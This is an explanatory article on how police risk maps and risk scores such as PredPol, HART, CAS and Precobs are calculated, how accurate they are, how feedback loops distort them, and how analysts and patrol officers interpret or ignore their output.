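# How Police Officers Use Algorithmic Risk Maps and Scores

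## Police risk maps and scores, and the officer who acts on them

Predictive policing is the use of software to estimate where crime is likely to happen, or who is likely to commit or suffer it. The software produces a risk score, a number or grade that shows how likely a particular event is, such as a burglary on a given street this evening or another assault by the same man within the year. A score has no effect until someone in the police uses it to decide, for example, whether to send a car, visit a victim or refuse bail. Police forces generally present that person as the safeguard against the software's mistakes.

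At the briefing for a late shift, a patrol officer might see a map of the district with a few small squares coloured in. The sergeant asks the officer to spend some time between calls in one square, which the software has marked for burglary. It covers a row of houses beside a railway station. The officer knows the row well but has no idea why it is coloured tonight, and has other jobs waiting.

In another town, an officer has just taken a statement from a woman whose former partner has threatened her. The officer fills in an on-screen questionnaire with questions about earlier violence, weapons and children, and the screen then shows a grade of medium. The grade will affect how much protection the woman gets. She seemed terrified, and the officer has to decide whether medium is right.

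Both officers are invented, but police in several countries have worked with tools like theirs. The patrol officer's map comes from a place-based system, software that predicts where and when crime is likely. The coloured square, which officers often call a box, is a predicted cell, a small area that the software marks as high-risk for a given shift. The grade comes from a person-based system, which grades individuals by their chance of offending or of being harmed. Rienks, a former department head in the Dutch national police, and Schuilenburg, a criminologist, make the same distinction (2020), calling the two types "predictive mapping" and "predictive identification".

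A system is place-based if its output describes places, even if it uses data about people. The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), for example, counted how many known suspects of a type of crime lived near each map square, according to its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

### What the officer may do with the output

Police officers who use risk scores already have a great deal of discretion, which is the freedom to decide where to go, whom to deal with and what to do. A system has a human in the loop when a person must review or act on its output before it has effect. An override is an officer's decision to depart from what the system recommends. Overriding sensibly is hard if the output is opaque, meaning that the officer cannot see the reasons for a score or map because they are secret, too complex or not on the screen. A coloured square shown without reasons is opaque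 even if the formula behind it is public.

"Human in the loop" covers jobs that have little in common, one of which is choosing among suggestions. In rough outline, the Dutch system, known as CAS, had staff at a police team's information hub combine its map with other police information and write a recommendation for where to send people. A 2022 ministerial answer in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, describes staff discussing the forecasts with operational colleagues and settling the week's approach together. *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, an article for Dutch police officers from Website voor de politie, goes further and says that data can never determine patrol rounds. Its example is Utrecht in the spring of 2018, where CAS kept showing a raised chance of car break-ins around parking garages, which the article treats as a reason to look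 for the underlying problem.

Approving a recommendation is a narrower task, because the officer with the questionnaire sees one grade on the screen and can either accept it or change it. Some systems also limit the changes. For example, officers using VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for violence by partners and former partners, can raise the computed grade but not lower it.

Officers may also be carrying out an instruction, in which case their remaining choice is mostly how to do it. A recent American case is extreme. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed an investigation by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, which found that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. The officer at the roadside did not make the prediction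 and may be in a poor position to question it.

An experiment in Philadelphia shows how much an officer's role can vary while the software stays the same. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe described it at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). In some zones, the researchers only made officers aware of the predictions. In others, the police put a marked or an unmarked car in the target area. Officers who only know about a prediction must decide how to respond to it, a decision someone else has already made for the crew of an assigned car.

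A single prediction can also pass through all of these roles. For example, an analyst picks four of ten map squares, a sergeant approves the list, and a patrol officer drives to those squares. The force can then truthfully report that a human reviewed the output, although the patrol officer did not assess it.

Official assurances tend not to separate these cases. In February 2026 a Dutch member of parliament asked how many times police had checked or approached citizens solely because of a high-risk area or score. The justice minister, van Weel (2026), gave no number in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme'*. He replied that an individual check needs its own legal basis and cannot rest on a risk score alone, so there was always a concrete reason and a human judgement before police acted. He stated the rule but gave no evidence of how often officers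 followed it.

### From hotspot maps to withdrawn systems

Police have always guessed where trouble will be. At the workshop, Ratcliffe gave the example of a sergeant who sends extra officers to an area with a bad reputation, a form of prediction with its own biases and no written method. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) traces systematic attempts at prediction back to the 1930s. Hotspot mapping usually assumes that crime will recur where it has occurred repeatedly.

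In 1994 the New York City police introduced Compstat, a management routine in which precinct commanders had to answer at regular meetings for the crime figures and maps of their areas. Compstat did not forecast crime, but it got superiors into the habit of asking about crime maps, which helps explain what officers later did with predictions.

The idea that an algorithm could predict hotspots arose around 2009, according to the law professor Andrew Ferguson, who spoke at the same workshop. The best-known product, PredPol, took its method from seismology, because a burglary raises the chance of similar burglaries nearby soon afterwards, much as an earthquake brings aftershocks. Its output was a map of 500-foot (about 150-metre) squares, with advice to patrol them or park a police car there. The tool could also track and report how long officers spent in a target area. Ferguson described two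 other early designs. One, a "patrol management system", forecast areas of risk from past crimes, seasons, weekdays and events, and suggested how police might respond. The other identified physical features that attract trouble, such as petrol stations open late at night, and proposed changes to the place.

Police forces adopted person-based systems alongside place-based ones. From the early 2010s, Chicago's police kept the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or attacker. In north-east England, Durham Constabulary built HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, to help custody officers make decisions about people under arrest. The Amsterdam police developed CAS, a place-based system, in 2014, and it later spread through the Dutch force. It divided each team's area into 125-metre squares and could show a team up to four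 types of crime on its map.

Most of these systems are no longer in use. Chicago ended its list in 2019, the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and Durham has since retired HART. In August 2023 the Dutch police gave up RTI-G, an instrument that estimated who would become violent. According to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023), a police spokeswoman said there had been doubts about its usefulness and that it was unclear whether officers were still using it. When the minister was later asked whether the tool might have confirmed existing prejudices about people from poorer districts, he answered, in Officiële Bekendmakingen, that nobody had studied the question and nobody would, since the tool was out of use.

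CAS followed, with a phase-out from 1 December 2025. Van Weel told parliament that CAS had helped in various teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear, its criteria no longer met current standards, and repairing it would take more effort than it was worth. Asked whether CAS had ever had clear goals or measurable criteria for success, he did not say that it had, but replied that the results of prevention are hard to measure. That is true, but the police had had ten years to try to measure them.

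### What is in use or planned in 2025 and 2026

The practice has continued despite these withdrawals. According to Ferguson, many of the first American programmes ended or changed shape while predictive analytics became a common part of everyday police systems. Its use is now harder to see because there is no longer a named product to count.

Estimates of how many UK police forces use predictive tools vary widely. Amnesty International's *UK* release on its report *Automated Racism* counts at least 33 forces that have used them, almost three quarters of the total, though some may since have stopped. Of these, 32 had used geographic tools and 11 had used tools that predict individuals' behaviour. Muir and O'Connell (2025), in the Police Foundation report *Policing and artificial intelligence*, cite older freedom-of-information research that found algorithmic decision aids in only about 15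 per cent of forces. They think the share has certainly risen, but only nine of the 43 forces they surveyed replied. Part of the gap between the two estimates must come from what each study counts as a predictive tool. The government's register of algorithmic tools does not resolve the question because forces need not contribute to it. Jorgensen and colleagues report that it had only two police entries as of 2025.

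The direction of British policy is much clearer than how widely police use risk maps and scores now. On 15 August 2025, UK ministers announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales in the press release *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, with £4 million for a first stage, prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Police Scotland's deputy chief constable, Bex Smith, told a Glasgow conference in autumn 2025 that the force meant to use data analytics to "anticipate" where crimes are likely and to target patrols accordingly, Futurescot reported. This intention came from a business plan, and officers did not yet have a system to use.

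In January 2026 Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, named predictive analytics as one of three major uses for AI in policing, according to *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals* (McCaffrey, 2026). The article also puts the number of AI projects being tested in British forces at around 100. The same month the Home Office announced £115 million for a national programme called PoliceAI, according to *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, a notice by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against such tools. Prediction is only part of the programme. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026), which covers the June launch, gives the aims as faster investigations and less administrative work. RUSI's *Police.AI*, a commentary from a defence and security think tank, lists predictive analytics among the possible tools.

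Police are already using a map to direct patrols. In April 2026 the UK government published a plan to halve knife crime. For the plan, it divided England and Wales into about 1.46 million hexagons of 0.1 square kilometres each, and fewer than 2.5 per cent of them contained all the knife crime that police recorded in the year to March 2025. The Home Office has shared the map with forces, and the government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* promises more patrols, cameras and live facial recognition in the worst places, with over £26 million for the 27 force areas that account for 90 per cent of knife crime.

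According to the plan, this map shows where knife crime has happened, so it is closer to an old hotspot map than to PredPol. Its hexagons are coarse, each more than six times the area of a CAS square. In Brixton, in south London, officers still had a good deal to decide. Police and the council started with two high-volume hexagons, then worked out for themselves which streets and junctions mattered, that phone robbery was the main driver, and where people were hiding knives.

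Forecasting is meant to come next. The plan provisionally sets aside £15 million over three years for better mapping, partly through AI. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme to Make Britain's Streets Safer* (14 April 2026) announces a second phase of the national crime map, with local pilots intended to cut targeted crimes by 30 per cent.

The Netherlands has moved away from risk maps but has kept a tool that assesses individuals. Preselect Recidive gives a first estimate of the risk that young people whom police question as suspects will reoffend, according to a government letter to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The minister believes police can use it responsibly in its current form, according to the papers of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The EU's AI Act forbids assessing a person's risk of offending solely by profiling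 and classes other tools that predict offending as high-risk.

Spain has used VioGén since 2007 and introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in early 2025. In Germany, use of the burglary-forecasting software Precobs has declined, and Baden-Württemberg gave it up in 2019. The German debate in 2025 was mostly about Palantir's software, which several state forces use to search and link their records rather than to mark map cells or grade people. Since 2017, Germany's federal criminal police have used RADAR-iTE to sort known Islamist extremists by their risk of serious violence.

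### Disregard and mechanical compliance

An officer who reviews a risk score should act on it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Officers can fail at this through disregard or mechanical compliance. In disregard, the officer does not read the output or does nothing about it, whereas an officer who overrides it has weighed it first. In mechanical compliance, the officer follows the output without judging it, so that the task can be recorded as done. The police could not say whether the RTI-G tool was still in use, which looks like thorough disregard. The tracking function that Ferguson described makes mechanical compliance easy, because it logs minutes spent in the target area, and an officer can accumulate those minutes by parking there.

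An officer with a low opinion of the software can produce both failures, ignoring the map or following it mechanically, depending on what the force records. Suppose a patrol officer thinks the coloured squares are worthless. In a week when nobody checks, the officer drives somewhere else. If the sergeant starts reading out how many minutes each car spent in the squares, the officer sits in one for a quarter of an hour and leaves, still thinking the map is worthless.

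Officers' responses also depend on how much effort it takes to disregard the output, which can differ between two systems in the same station. Ignoring a map takes no effort. Ignoring a grade on a domestic abuse form may be impossible because the form will not close without one, and changing the grade may mean writing a justification and taking the blame if the choice turns out badly. The same officer could reasonably ignore the map in the morning and accept the grade in the afternoon. Opaque output makes both ignoring the map and accepting the grade more likely, since an officer who cannot see why a square is coloured or why a grade is medium has nothing to check it against.

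## How a risk map or score is calculated

Place-based software colours a square on the patrol map when its risk score is among the highest in the area for that shift. The score may come from a formula short enough to work out by hand or from several hundred decision trees. The method affects how anyone could explain to an officer why the square was coloured.

### PredPol's formula

PredPol's method is at the simple end. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version they tried out in Los Angeles and Kent. For every square on the map, the software calculated λ, the number of crimes to expect there per day:

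λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is a background rate that represents whatever makes the place more or less prone to crime all year round. The software has no information about railway stations or dark alleys, so it estimates μ from the crimes that police recorded in the square over the past 365 days. The formula then adds an amount for each earlier crime, which happened at time tᵢ. This amount is θω immediately after the crime and then decays at a speed set by ω. Over all the days that follow, the amounts added for one crime total θ, so θ is the average number of further crimes, or aftershocks in the earthquake analogy, that each crime directly sets off.

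Suppose μ is 0.02 (one burglary every 50 days), θ is 0.3, ω is 0.1, and the square had burglaries one day ago and five days ago. Yesterday's burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.1), or about 0.027, to the square's rate. The older one adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.5), or about 0.018. The total rate is then about 0.065 burglaries a day. A second square, a few streets away, has a background rate of 0.05 and no recent burglaries. It has more burglaries in a typical year, but the first square ranks higher tonight. If neither square has another burglary, the second will rank higher within five days.

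The software has to estimate μ, θ and ω from records that do not show which burglaries were aftershocks. It starts by guessing the three values, then uses them to calculate the probability that each earlier crime set off each later one. It revises the values to fit those probabilities and repeats the calculation and revision until the values barely change. In the example, a new burglary in the first square today would have a 31 per cent chance of being background crime and a 69 per cent chance of being an aftershock.

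In Los Angeles the software ranked the squares every morning and put the top 20 on the map, however quiet the district was. A square can therefore rank high even when its expected crime rate is very low. The first square in the example has had two burglaries in a week, but the chance of a day without another is still exp(−0.065), or about 94%. An officer who goes there will usually find nothing, even if the calculation is perfect.

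At roll call, officers received a printed report with a map of the squares and a list of the nearest cross streets. The report did not give the reason for the ranking, which would fit in a few words, such as "two burglaries here this week".

### HunchLab's longer list of inputs

PredPol uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. HunchLab, a competing product, adds information about the neighbourhood and the day. *HunchLab* (2014), a brochure from Azavea, the Philadelphia company that made the software, lists possible inputs including bars, bus stops, known offenders nearby, social and economic data, the season, holidays, sporting events and the weather. The software uses past records to calculate how much each input counts, separately for each type of crime.

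*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) explains how to calculate a risk score using decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a map cell. The first tree predicts whether a crime will happen in the cell, a second tree corrects the first one's mistakes, and the process continues for several hundred rounds. A final step converts the result into an expected number of crimes per cell, so the score means much the same as PredPol's λ, although nobody could calculate it by hand.

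The brochure's list does not reliably show which data went into a particular map. In the Philadelphia experiment, the software used neither weather nor events. It had crime counts for periods from three days to a year, distances to schools and hospitals, and figures on household income and empty houses. Ratcliffe and colleagues could not determine which of these had mattered, because the log files were no longer available after Azavea sold the product in 2018.

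Factors other than the likelihood of crime affected the map. Azavea let police departments give some crimes more weight than others, so a modest chance of an assault could outrank a larger chance of a burglary. In Philadelphia, the software also shuffled its top cells slightly at random, because officers in another city had found it boring to keep going back to the same place. A square might therefore have been coloured on a given night partly by chance.

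### HART's voting trees

Durham's HART graded people instead of places. Custody officers were to consult it when deciding whether to prosecute, grant bail or use a scheme that avoids court. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) describes and tests the tool. A "high" grade was a forecast that the person would commit a serious offence within two years, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. "Moderate" was a forecast of less serious offences only, and "low" was a forecast of no offence at all.

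Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist, built HART with Durham police, using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Most of its 34 inputs concerned the person's record, such as age at first offence, the number of earlier violent or drug offences, and the years since the last one. Others were age, gender, home postcode and the number of police intelligence reports about the person. One came from Mosaic, a commercial product that sorts British households into types. *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the privacy campaign Big Brother Watch, drew attention to a Mosaic category called "Asian Heritage". According to the Law Gazette, Durham later said it had stopped using Mosaic.

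HART is a random forest made up of 509 decision trees. Each tree is built from a random selection of past cases and inputs, so the trees differ and their individual mistakes partly cancel out. Each tree votes for one of three grades, and the grade with the most votes wins, so a grade can win with little more than a third of the votes. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) counts over 4.2 million decision points in the forest. According to the paper, the force could publish them all, but understanding them would take an enormous amount of time. Full publication would therefore still leave HART opaque to a custody officer.

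For Durham, the worst mistake HART could make was to grade someone as low risk who then committed a serious offence. To make this mistake rare, the builders set the random forest to weight it more heavily than other errors, accepting more false alarms in return. Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that the builders had not used. The table gives each combination of grade and outcome as a share of all these events.

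| HART's grade | Serious offence within two years | Less serious offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

The weighting worked as intended. HART made the worst mistake 108 times and the opposite mistake, grading someone high who then committed no offence, 332 times. The false alarms were harmful too. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, people graded high could not join the scheme that offered an alternative to prosecution, and HART gave that grade 3,292 times between 2016 and 2021. In Urwin's test, only about a third of the high grades were correct.

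In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Barnes gives HART's best-known figure, calling the system "98% accurate" at avoiding the most dangerous error. The figure comes from the bottom row of the table, where about 2 per cent of the people HART graded low went on to commit a serious offence. It leaves out a much larger group, the roughly 730 custody events that HART graded moderate and a serious offence followed. A custody officer who had heard only the 98 per cent figure could easily trust a moderate grade too much.

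### Accuracy and precision when events are rare

Overall accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, is a bad measure for rare events. In Urwin's test, a serious offence followed about 12 per cent of custody events, so a rule that never graded anyone high would have been right about serious offences 88 per cent of the time. On the same yes-or-no question, HART was right 82 per cent of the time, even though it gave a high grade in more than half of the cases that led to a serious offence and the rule would have identified none of them.

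Critics can also misuse accuracy figures. Fair Trials reports that a later study put HART's overall accuracy at 53.8 per cent and compares this to flipping a coin. But HART had three grades, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. A better comparison is with calling everyone moderate, which would have been right 48 per cent of the time in 2013. HART's later result still looks weak against that.

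*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports the most extreme case of this problem. It draws on interviews with 27 people working on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. One of them, a modeller in a regional police department, was predicting where car accidents would happen. The data had 40 million records and very few crashes, so the model seemed to be 100 per cent accurate, which looked great to senior managers. But its precision, the share of flagged cases in which the predicted event happens, was only 20 per cent. The modeller had concluded that people understood only a plain statement that there was a one in five chance of an accident here tomorrow.

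An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that 1,000 of a million records include a crash, and that a model flags 1,000 records, 200 of them correctly. Its 800 false alarms and 800 missed crashes make 1,600 errors, so it is 99.8 per cent accurate. A model that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate. Yet a precision of 20 per cent would be impressive here, because a flagged record would be 200 times as likely as the average one to include a crash. A tool with low precision can still be useful, but officers should expect most of its flags to be wrong.

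Crime maps can have far lower precision than that. In one part of Los Angeles, the software marked 40 squares a day, and 46 crimes fell inside them over 117 days when officers did not have the map. That is roughly one crime for every hundred squares, even though the squares contained nearly five times as much crime as randomly placed squares would have. Better software could not raise the figure very far. In the Philadelphia districts that Ratcliffe and colleagues used for comparison, about 70 per cent of the eight-hour evening shifts passed without a violent crime anywhere in the district. Even on those shifts, the experiment required three marked cells per district.

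### What the records leave out

All of these figures were calculated by checking predictions against police records, which are incomplete. For HART, "no offence" meant no offence recorded in Durham's own systems. Oswald and colleagues point out that HART did not use data from other forces or the national police databases, so a person with a long record elsewhere could look harmless. They give this as a reason why a custody officer, who can often see more information, must make the final decision.

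Records can also mislead because of how they were created. The modeller with the collision data had built another model to forecast missing-person reports. One woman called the police whenever her child was out after ten at night, and the child was usually home half an hour later. Because of her calls, children always seemed to go missing at ten in the model, and the modeller had to delete the calls by hand.

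The same department tried to predict where human trafficking would happen, but had hardly any reports to work with. After a tip-off, someone in the intelligence unit looked into car washes, which police had rarely investigated before. The resulting cases entered the data, and from then on the model predicted trafficking only at car washes. In the modeller's words, "we've essentially produced models that tell us where car washes are". Such a map would misleadingly appear to work, because officers who followed it would sometimes find trafficking at a car wash, but it would not lead them to places where nobody had looked.

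In that case a tip-off changed where police looked, but a prediction can do the same. If the software sends officers to a street, they may record offences there that they would otherwise have missed, and those records then raise the street's score. Earthquake forecasting does not have this problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the explanation that seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens.

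Jorgensen and colleagues consider feedback a bigger problem for offences that police discover than for those that the public reports. Many burglary victims call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas drug possession usually enters the records because an officer searched someone. The Los Angeles trial dealt with burglary and car crime, for which feedback is less of a problem.

Feedback can also affect people's grades. Big Brother Watch quotes a warning from a draft of the paper by Oswald and colleagues, two of whom had worked on HART. If police concentrated on the postcodes with the highest forecasts, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would go into the next version of the model.

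### What simulations show about feedback

Researchers have mostly studied feedback in simulations, because no real city has a record of the crimes its police missed. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and used public health data to estimate where people used drugs. The simulated police kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, and the predictions diverged from the estimated drug use.

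*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how crime records can skew where police are sent. One officer patrols two neighbourhoods, and an urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in the first and a black ball for each one in the second. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. Suppose a visit has a 10 per cent chance of uncovering a crime in the first neighbourhood and an 11 per cent chance in the second. A fair split would send the officer to the second slightly more than half the time, but Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer ends up going there almost always. The second neighbourhood gains balls a little faster, which leads to more visits and so to still more balls. If the crime rates are equal, the split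 settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, and further patrolling does not correct it.

Including crimes reported by residents reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose also discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If police go to a neighbourhood 90 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there would be left out. With this change, the simulated patrols settled close to the true crime rates. A department could filter the data this way without changing the software.

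The proof makes generous assumptions, including that residents report crime at the true rate in every area. The researchers admit that their correction might fail if this is false. In a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, districts where victims reported crime less often got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of the actual level of crime. This bias appeared even without feedback from patrols.

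In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 days of recorded crime in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions, using either PredPol's method or hotspot mapping to direct the police. Feedback appeared with both, which undermines the idea that a force can avoid it by going back to its old hotspot maps. On average, PredPol led police to a larger share of crimes than hotspot mapping in seven of the eight set-ups, and in five it produced a smaller gap between the police presence in Black and White neighbourhoods. However, PredPol's bias grew faster, so its gap might have become the larger one in a longer run. In some set-ups the extra police went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what critics of these systems usually expect.

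The study by Semsar and colleagues does not show what happened in Baltimore, though. They treated police records as a complete list of crimes, so they left out offences that never reached the police. They also assumed that every crime, whatever the neighbourhood, had the same 40 per cent chance of being reported, which rules out the problem found in the Bogotá simulation.

In both the urn model and the Baltimore simulation, patrols do not prevent crime. If patrols do prevent it, the feedback can reverse. Patrols make a marked street quiet, its score drops, and the software stops marking it. Azavea used this as an argument for including bars and bus stops, which stay where they are. A police project leader in a large city similarly told Veale and colleagues that the chance of a correct prediction "just tanked" in the first four weeks of a trial, apparently because crime moved or offenders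 reacted. The team began retraining the model every two or three weeks, adding data on where police had been, and by the third update accuracy had started to recover.

The simulations also assume that officers go to the areas marked on the map. The Markup, an American news organisation, analysed 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties. The software marked areas with many Black, Latino or poor residents most often, as critics had feared. But in the 11 places that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in marked areas was the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. Officers may have patrolled these areas without making extra arrests, or they may not have gone there at all. Only one department supplied more than a few days of data on how police responded to the predictions, and The Markup doubted the data's accuracy because there was so little of it.

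## How a prediction becomes an instruction to an officer

Several people in a police force handle a prediction before it reaches a patrol officer, and each of them can change or stop it. In *Criminal Futures*, Egbert and Leese (2021) traced these steps in seven German and four Swiss forces between 2016 and 2019. They interviewed 62 people, mostly police officers, at every level from crime analysis to patrol, and sat with analysts as they worked. Six of the forces used the burglary-prediction software Precobs at some point, so this section follows a Precobs alert.

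### From the software to the analyst

In the summer of 2016, an officer in a Swiss police station loaded the weekend's burglaries into Precobs, software that looks for burglaries resembling the work of professionals, who often strike again in the same neighbourhood within days. It relies on a few details, such as the time, the method, the type of home and the items stolen. When a burglary fits the pattern, Precobs issues an alert for the surrounding area, usually for five to seven days. The number of alerts rises and falls with the burglaries, whereas PredPol marks a fixed number of squares each day.

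The officer compared each alert with the underlying data, rejected one because the burglary seemed to result from relationship trouble, and approved the rest. This check adds knowledge that the software lacks. Analysts told Egbert and Leese about a television that someone had taken back after a break-up, bicycles stolen from a basement, and a flat that had stood empty for four weeks, where an intruder might only have wanted a place to sleep. Police can record all of these as burglaries, but none suggests a professional burglar who will soon return.

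The analyst is in a better position to object to an alert than anyone else who handles it. Senior officers told analysts they could reject alerts. One force required analysts to explain each decision to a colleague first, and another gave them a checklist of possible objections. Analysts accepted about half of the alerts in some forces and up to 80 per cent in others.

Those rates do not measure how good the decisions were, and the analysts had a reason to approve too many alerts. Several hinted that it was safer to accept a doubtful alert than to explain later why they had rejected one that came true. An approved alert that came to nothing was not clearly a mistake, because the patrols may have scared the burglar off. Official guidance also told analysts to reject an alert only when they knew something that clearly contradicted it, such as an arrest that was not yet in the database. Often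 they had only a gut feeling, which may have been sound but was hard to defend against a calculation.

Analysts also cut the number of alerts because the force had too few patrols. One analyst with twenty active alerts at once could not send officers to all of them and, having no criteria for choosing, picked at random. Others changed the software's settings so that it produced fewer alerts, though only experienced analysts dared to do this. People further along the chain who saw the shorter list could not tell whether alerts were missing because they were implausible or because there were too few patrols.

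### From the memo to the patrol

The analyst turns an approved alert into a one-page memo with a map and details of the original burglary. By default, Precobs draws a 400-metre circle around the burglary, but analysts can replace it with a shape that follows main roads or railway lines, which are more likely to mark the edge of a burglar's territory. Analysts learned to take care over the maps after one included a river and patrol officers joked that they now had to police fish. Some forces removed the coloured tiles that showed past burglary levels, because officers went to the red tiles and neglected the yellow and green ones.

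The memo includes nothing about the quality of the data or how confident the analyst was, so an alert that two analysts argued over for ten minutes looks the same as one that convinced everybody.

In most of the forces, the memo then goes by email to a central planning unit, which decides whether and how to act on it. Planners know how many officers are on duty and what else needs doing, such as policing a football match. They can object that they have nobody to send, but the memo gives them little basis for questioning the prediction. The analyst no longer controls what happens to the prediction at this stage. One analyst described the job at this point as the "guilty conscience" who rings colleagues to tell them there is a new alert.

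The local supervisor passes the alert on to patrol officers at the briefing before their shift. The officers usually get a handout, which is the memo with most of the text removed and a larger map. It gives the dates of the alert, a few facts about the burglary and the kind of patrol wanted. They relied mainly on the briefing and the handout. Many forces also put the memos on their intranet, but officers admitted that they rarely looked there. Egbert and Leese contrast this with a 2012 IBM advertisement, in which equipment in the patrol car gets an officer to a shop just before the robber arrives.

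Egbert and Leese argue that each of these steps makes the prediction look more certain. The calculation shows that burglary may be somewhat more likely in an area for a few days, while the handout shows a map with a danger zone on it. The handout contains no information that a patrol officer could use to dispute the prediction. Officers could still choose not to go to the area, and their supervisors would probably never find out, because data protection law and opposition from police unions prevented German and Swiss forces from tracking their patrol cars.

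Most of the patrol officers said they went to the marked areas when they could. But an analyst reported that on busy days between Thursday and Saturday, crews near the city centre went from one call to the next and had no time for these areas. One patrol officer said that when in doubt, they gave the alert lower priority. The forces therefore did not know the dosage, the amount of police time spent in a marked area. If burglaries continued there, the prediction might have been useless, or the patrol might have been busy elsewhere, for example at a traffic accident.

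### The Dutch interpreters

Precobs analysts mostly approved or rejected the software's output, but intelligence officers in the same role at a police station in a large Dutch city ended up replacing that output. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg's (2021) doctoral thesis, describes how this happened between October 2016 and April 2019. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing the station's intelligence officers and did some of their work herself. The study also includes 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers. A later version appeared in *Organization Science* as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022).

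Before the Dutch police had CAS, which maps crime risk in 125-metre squares, their intelligence officers had a low-status office job looking things up in police databases for colleagues. After a trial of CAS in five cities, evaluators from the Dutch police academy proposed that these officers should also explain its predictions to the local police managers who decided where to send patrols. The data scientists who had built CAS did not think the intelligence officers needed to know how it worked to do this, and one said that they "just get the maps".

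At first the intelligence officers copied every prediction into a weekly list, which contained on average 28 time slots and 56 locations. Producing one list required them to choose from a drop-down menu 168 times. They were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true, and they assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers did not know, and found the list too long to use.

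The intelligence officers then asked the data scientists to show the main factors that led CAS to mark each square, and one officer said that even the top three would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables but said that the algorithm did not easily display the reasons for a prediction.

That answer is surprising, because CAS used logistic regression. In its standard form, this method multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Someone could therefore have calculated which of the 47 variables contributed most to a given square's score. This would have given the intelligence officers some idea of whether a square was coloured because of recent crimes or because of who lived there, although it would not have explained what causes burglary and can mislead when variables overlap. Waardenburg attributes the opacity to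 the amount of data and the number of predictions. The way the police had organised the work must have contributed too, since the data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers only about twice a year.

The intelligence officers also used their local knowledge to question what looked like mistakes in CAS, but they had no power to get the software changed. When people come home from work and find a break-in, the police report gives a range of times, such as 8:00 to 18:00. The intelligence officers concluded that CAS counted only the start of the range, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They suggested a different calculation, and the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". Another intelligence officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car break-ins in places where cars were not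 allowed, and a data scientist answered that it really was a parking area.

They had more success with the police. They showed patrol officers printed predictions and asked for their opinions. They also asked managers how much information they wanted, and the managers said "as little as possible". The weekly list shrank to five time slots and two locations. The intelligence officers added details from police files, such as outdated locks, student housing or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners, and sometimes the names of possible suspects.

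These changes made the predictions easier to use, but they also had drawbacks. The intelligence officers deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, and those may have been the predictions most likely to give the police new information. Adding suspects' names is more troubling. The police had kept data on individuals out of the algorithm to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers then added suspects by hand when a manager asked for them. A patrol officer who saw a name next to a marked area could easily have assumed that the software had linked the two.

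Managers liked the shorter advice. Around this time, burglaries in the area fell by 47 per cent in a year and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, though Waardenburg notes that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime. The managers gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings to present advice.

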